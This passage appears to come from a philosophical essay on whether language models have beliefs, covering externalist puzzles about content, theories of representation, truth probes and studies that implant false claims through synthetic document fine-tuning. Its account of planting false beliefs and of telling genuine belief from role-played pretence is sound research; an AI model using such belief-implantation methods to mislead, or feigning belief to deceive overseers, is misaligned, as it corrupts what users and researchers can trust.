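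Adding more patients could not distinguish the two models with identical weights in the two arthritis communities, because both would have the same *z* for every patient. An internalist who says the models share a belief would still have to describe its content without simply taking the word "arthritis" from the prompt.

David Lewis developed one response to Quine, which is to prefer interpretations that refer to more natural things. This is a good reason to choose rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. It helps less in choosing between arthritis and tharthritis, because arthritis is already an assortment of diseases grouped by a definition, and tharthritis is not obviously less natural.

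The answer may also be more precise than the belief. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans, and the waiter asks, "How many?" She wanted some beans, not a particular number, but if she has to answer, her words will express a more specific desire than the one she had. Dennett thinks that putting beliefs into words can make them seem more specific in the same way. When an experimenter asks for the probability of "arthritis", the model has to answer using that word, even if nothing in its behaviour distinguishes arthritis from tharthritis. In that case, we could say that the model is confident that the woman with swollen knuckles has some disease of this kind, and leave open whether it has any belief about thighs.

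## Evidence from inside the model

The hypotheses that a model believes a patient has arthritis and that it believes he has tharthritis can predict exactly the same answers. Researchers can also look inside the model, where they can read and change every number. Representationalists think this is the right place to look for beliefs, because on their view believing that p means having an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role in what the believer infers and does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Schwitzgebel, himself a dispositionalist, has written that probably most philosophers of mind hold some version of this view.

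### How an internal state comes to be about something

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, or anything at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein review the main theories and argue that language models meet the conditions of each one.

Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given that state and some background conditions. Other theorists require only that the state make p more probable. The best-known example of such information in a language model comes from Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or describing the board. Using only the model's activations, probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty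 with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

However, a model might carry information it never uses. In principle, a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it, even if the model never did. Jerry Fodor therefore required that a representation help cause what the system does. The Othello researchers tested this by editing the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. So the model was using the information, although later work suggests it also relied on many one-off rules.

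Some causal theories say that a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. These theories seem to imply that text-only models can't represent cats, because cats don't directly cause anything in them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes the model's activations. They add that any causal theory has to allow for indirect connections. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both.

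According to structural theories, a state represents the world as a map does, because its parts are related to each other in the same way as the things they represent. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples that named only northerly or easterly positions. GPT-3 could then name southerly and westerly positions correctly, which suggests that its representations of the four directions were related as the directions themselves are. But different things can share a structure, so structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about.

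Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. Similarly, training preserves whatever improves a model's predictions. Changes to the weights are directed, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter because both processes give a system something it is supposed to do.

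They conclude that models represent the world, but not that models have beliefs, because a state that guides a model's output under one prompt and not under another may lack the causal role a belief needs. Their conclusion also doesn't solve the arthritis problem, because informational, causal and teleosemantic theories all tie what a state represents to something outside the model. Although the two models have identical weights, the state behind the word "arthritis" in each would be about whichever ailments people in that model's community were writing about.

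### Vector grounding and conceptual role

Coelho Mollo and Millière's "vector grounding problem" is the question of how the vectors inside a network could be about the world without getting their meaning from the people who interpret them. Their broadly teleosemantic answer is that post-training can reward a model for answers that are true or helpful, not merely probable, and this can give its internal states the function of tracking things in the world. They think pre-training alone might do the same in limited domains. If they are right, a state's function depends on how the network was trained, so inspecting the finished network would not reveal it.

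In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a system's internal states relate to one another. On this view, a state is the concept of arthritis partly because it is connected to the concepts of pain, joints and old age. Since these relations are inside the system, we have to examine a model's internal states to find out what they mean.

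Defining a concept by its conceptual role suits an internalist, but conceptual role alone does not determine which ailments the concept of arthritis applies to. The view also needs a way to decide which relations matter. The arthritis patient connects arthritis with thighs and his doctor doesn't. If every such difference counted, they would not share a concept even when they agree that his ankles hurt.

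### How researchers train a truth probe

Most attempts to find beliefs inside models have used probes that try to separate true sentences from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train theirs in a typical way:

1. They collect sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and label each one true or false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the final full stop, where the network can draw on the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
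3. They subtract the average of all these lists, which leaves the differences between sentences.
4. An algorithm looks for 4,096 weights that make the weighted sum high for sentences labelled true and low for those labelled false.
5. They test the probe on sentences that it has not seen.

If *h* is the list for one sentence after the subtraction and *w* is the list of weights, the probe's estimate is

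Pr(true) = *σ*(*w* · *h*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. For example, a weighted sum of 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probe's probability that the sentence is true.

### Four standards for a belief

A probe can sort sentences correctly by detecting something other than a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet before we treat it as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

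The first is accuracy. On questions that a model should be able to answer, what the probe reads should mostly be true, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But researchers have to check this on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

A coherent probe must give the same label to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite labels to a sentence and its negation. Its labels for combinations of sentences should also be consistent with its labels for the individual sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe will not confidently label as true both the claim that it is even and the claim that it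 is odd. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this partly on practical grounds. A model might keep track of truth differently in different subjects, but then we couldn't use what we learned about cities to discover what it believed about medicine.

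Finally, the model has to use the state in deciding what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers pushed its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the state had been guiding its advice. Testing for use is harder for beliefs than for grammar because a belief's effect depends on the system's goals, and a deceptive model, for example, would also benefit from true beliefs.

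The use standard best separates belief from stored information, and representationalists care about it most. Herrmann and Levinstein adopted this approach partly because they doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's results have since weakened that doubt, but they don't show what inside the model produces the pattern.

### Probes that fail on new sentences

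The evidence on uniformity is mostly discouraging. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on facts about cities, counting and arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on sentences of the same kind from layer 4 of 32 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, rating the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as less likely to be true than false sentences of the same form. They seemed to detect only whether a city and a country belong together.

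The problem disappeared in the middle layers, where the same training produced probes that also worked on negated sentences. For sentences that involved arithmetic or counting how many of five cities are in Germany, probes could detect truth only in even later layers. Probes also transferred less well when judging a sentence took several steps. Instructing the model to assess whether a sentence was correct changed the truth direction and could make probes transfer better between kinds of factual sentences.

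*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others. The more similar two probes' directions were, the better they transferred to each other's tasks (correlation 0.59). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) did find consistent truth directions in more capable models, though not in weaker ones. It says that its probes may not measure truth, and it leaves open whether the models use what the probes detect.

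All of these models are small by current standards, so larger ones may represent truth more uniformly. A failed probe also doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs, since a person's beliefs about geography and arithmetic might look quite different in a brain scan. But the failures do show that a probe's success on familiar sentences is weak evidence about what it detects on unfamiliar ones, and researchers most want to use probes on sentences whose truth they don't already know.

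### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also study belief by trying to implant one in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims. Some were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors or invented news events, dated before or after the end of the model's training data. They compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, editing the parts of the network that store related facts, and synthetic document fine-tuning. For the last, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

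They then tested what they call belief depth. To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but did not appear. For example, a model given the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F) might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both prompting and document training produced answers that fitted the false claims, though often not the absurd ones. Editing mostly failed to produce such answers.

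To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Claims given in the prompt often failed these tests, while most claims implanted by training on documents passed. Six of the claims were also tested in a reasoning model with up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning, and the model reversed its initial view while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

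The test of internal similarity began with an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did this both for claims implanted by training on documents and for claims given in the prompt, but the model readily abandoned the prompted claims when challenged. Relying on this probe alone would therefore have meant attributing beliefs to the model that it did not hold firmly.

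In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, and trained probes to detect falsehood on all the subjects but one. On the remaining subject, the probes detected most of the false claims, but they missed every invented event dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. Slocum and colleagues take such misses as evidence that the model believes the claims. They also warn that detecting a false claim doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might detect that difference.

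The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Either result alone would have been misleading. This resembles the fragmented mind that David Lewis described. Simply saying that the model does or doesn't believe the law would be a poor guide to its next answer.

The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing belief. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this objection. They told a model that hadn't been trained on a false claim to pretend the claim was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. It abandoned plausible false claims much more often than models trained on documents asserting them. According to the post,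 harmful claims make a slightly better test, but models sometimes role-play those too.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim that appears inside a special tag. On simple questions about claims it had not been trained on, the share of answers that treated the claim as true without citing the tag rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent as the number of training claims grew to 10,000. They then looked for signs of hidden disbelief by using a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed false claims, but in the trained model they were no more prominent for false claims than for true ones.

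This is useful evidence against simple pretence, in which a model internally represents a claim as false while behaving as if it were true. It is weaker evidence of a lasting belief, because the trained model gave in to objections more easily than models trained on documents about a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger also define "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

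### Where the that-clause comes from

David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious goal, propositional interpretability, which is to identify a model's attitudes to whole propositions. Much existing work looks for concepts inside a model, but we can know that a model is representing arthritis without knowing whether it believes that a patient has arthritis, doubts it or is considering how to treat it. The ideal would be a "thought log", a running record of what the system believes, wants and considers probable, with entries such as "believes, with confidence 0.8, that the patient has arthritis".

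A truth probe does not justify the English words we put after "the model believes that". It learns from sentences that people have written and labelled, and when it responds to a new sentence, we use that sentence to state the belief. At best, the probe shows that the model treats the sentence as true. It might therefore replace the assumption that the model's output is sincere, which would be valuable, since a model can be trained to say almost anything. We would still have to assume that the public meaning of the sentence is the content of the belief.

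Suppose researchers in both arthritis communities train probes on the same sentences about cities and then apply them to "Arthritis can occur in the thigh". The models have identical weights, so both probes output the same number, say 0.9. The first team reports a false belief about arthritis, and the second reports a true belief about tharthritis. If the teams had included that sentence in their training sets, the first would have labelled it false and the second true, so they would have fitted different probes to the same activations.

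Newer methods rely less on labels. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features without labelled examples, and other methods use a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. But a researcher still has to name each feature, usually by looking at the passages that activate it, and the descriptions are still in words, so both communities would call the relevant feature "arthritis".

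A system that stored its beliefs in English would still have this problem. For the agents in Smallville, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for a belief that p is a sentence in the agent's memory file that means that p. Suppose the file of Klaus's neighbour contains the sentence "Klaus has arthritis". Whether she believes that he has arthritis or tharthritis depends on what "arthritis" means in her file, just as it would if she had said the sentence aloud.

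### One representation or two

Internal evidence can still show whether a thinker connects two words with one notion or two, which the words' public meanings don't settle. In Loar's example, Paul has separate beliefs about "arthrite" and "arthritis", and Loar could tell them apart only by imagining what Paul would infer and do. With a model, researchers can alter what it has stored under one word and see whether its answers about the other change.

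Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test across languages, implanting false claims using only English documents and then asking about them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The model's answers fitted the false claims about as often as they did in English. This is good evidence that, for these claims, the model did not keep a separate belief for each language, and it fits other findings of features that several languages share. But the model was trained on 40,000 documents about each claim, far more than a model usually sees about an obscure fact, so the result doesn't show that ordinary knowledge carries over between languages equally well.

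Researchers could test whether a model has one notion of Paderewski or two by teaching it something new about the pianist, such as where he was born, and then asking where the prime minister was born. This would be more informative than comparing vectors. The vectors for "arthritis" and "gout" are probably similar in any model because both are painful diseases of the joints, but the model could still have a separate notion of each. A word's vector also changes with the sentence around it, so a model could represent "Paderewski" differently in a concert review and in a history of Poland without treating the pianist and the prime minister as two men, as Peter does.

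These tests bear on what Loar called psychological content, the way a thinker conceives of things. They could also help us interpret the model that outputs "Arthritis can occur in the thigh". If changing the state behind its answers about swollen knuckles also changed its answers about thighs, the model would probably be applying one notion to both. If only the answers about knuckles changed, it might be using "arthritis" for two notions, and a single belief report would misdescribe it. The result would be the same in both communities, so it could show how many notions the model has but not whether any of them is the notion of arthritis.
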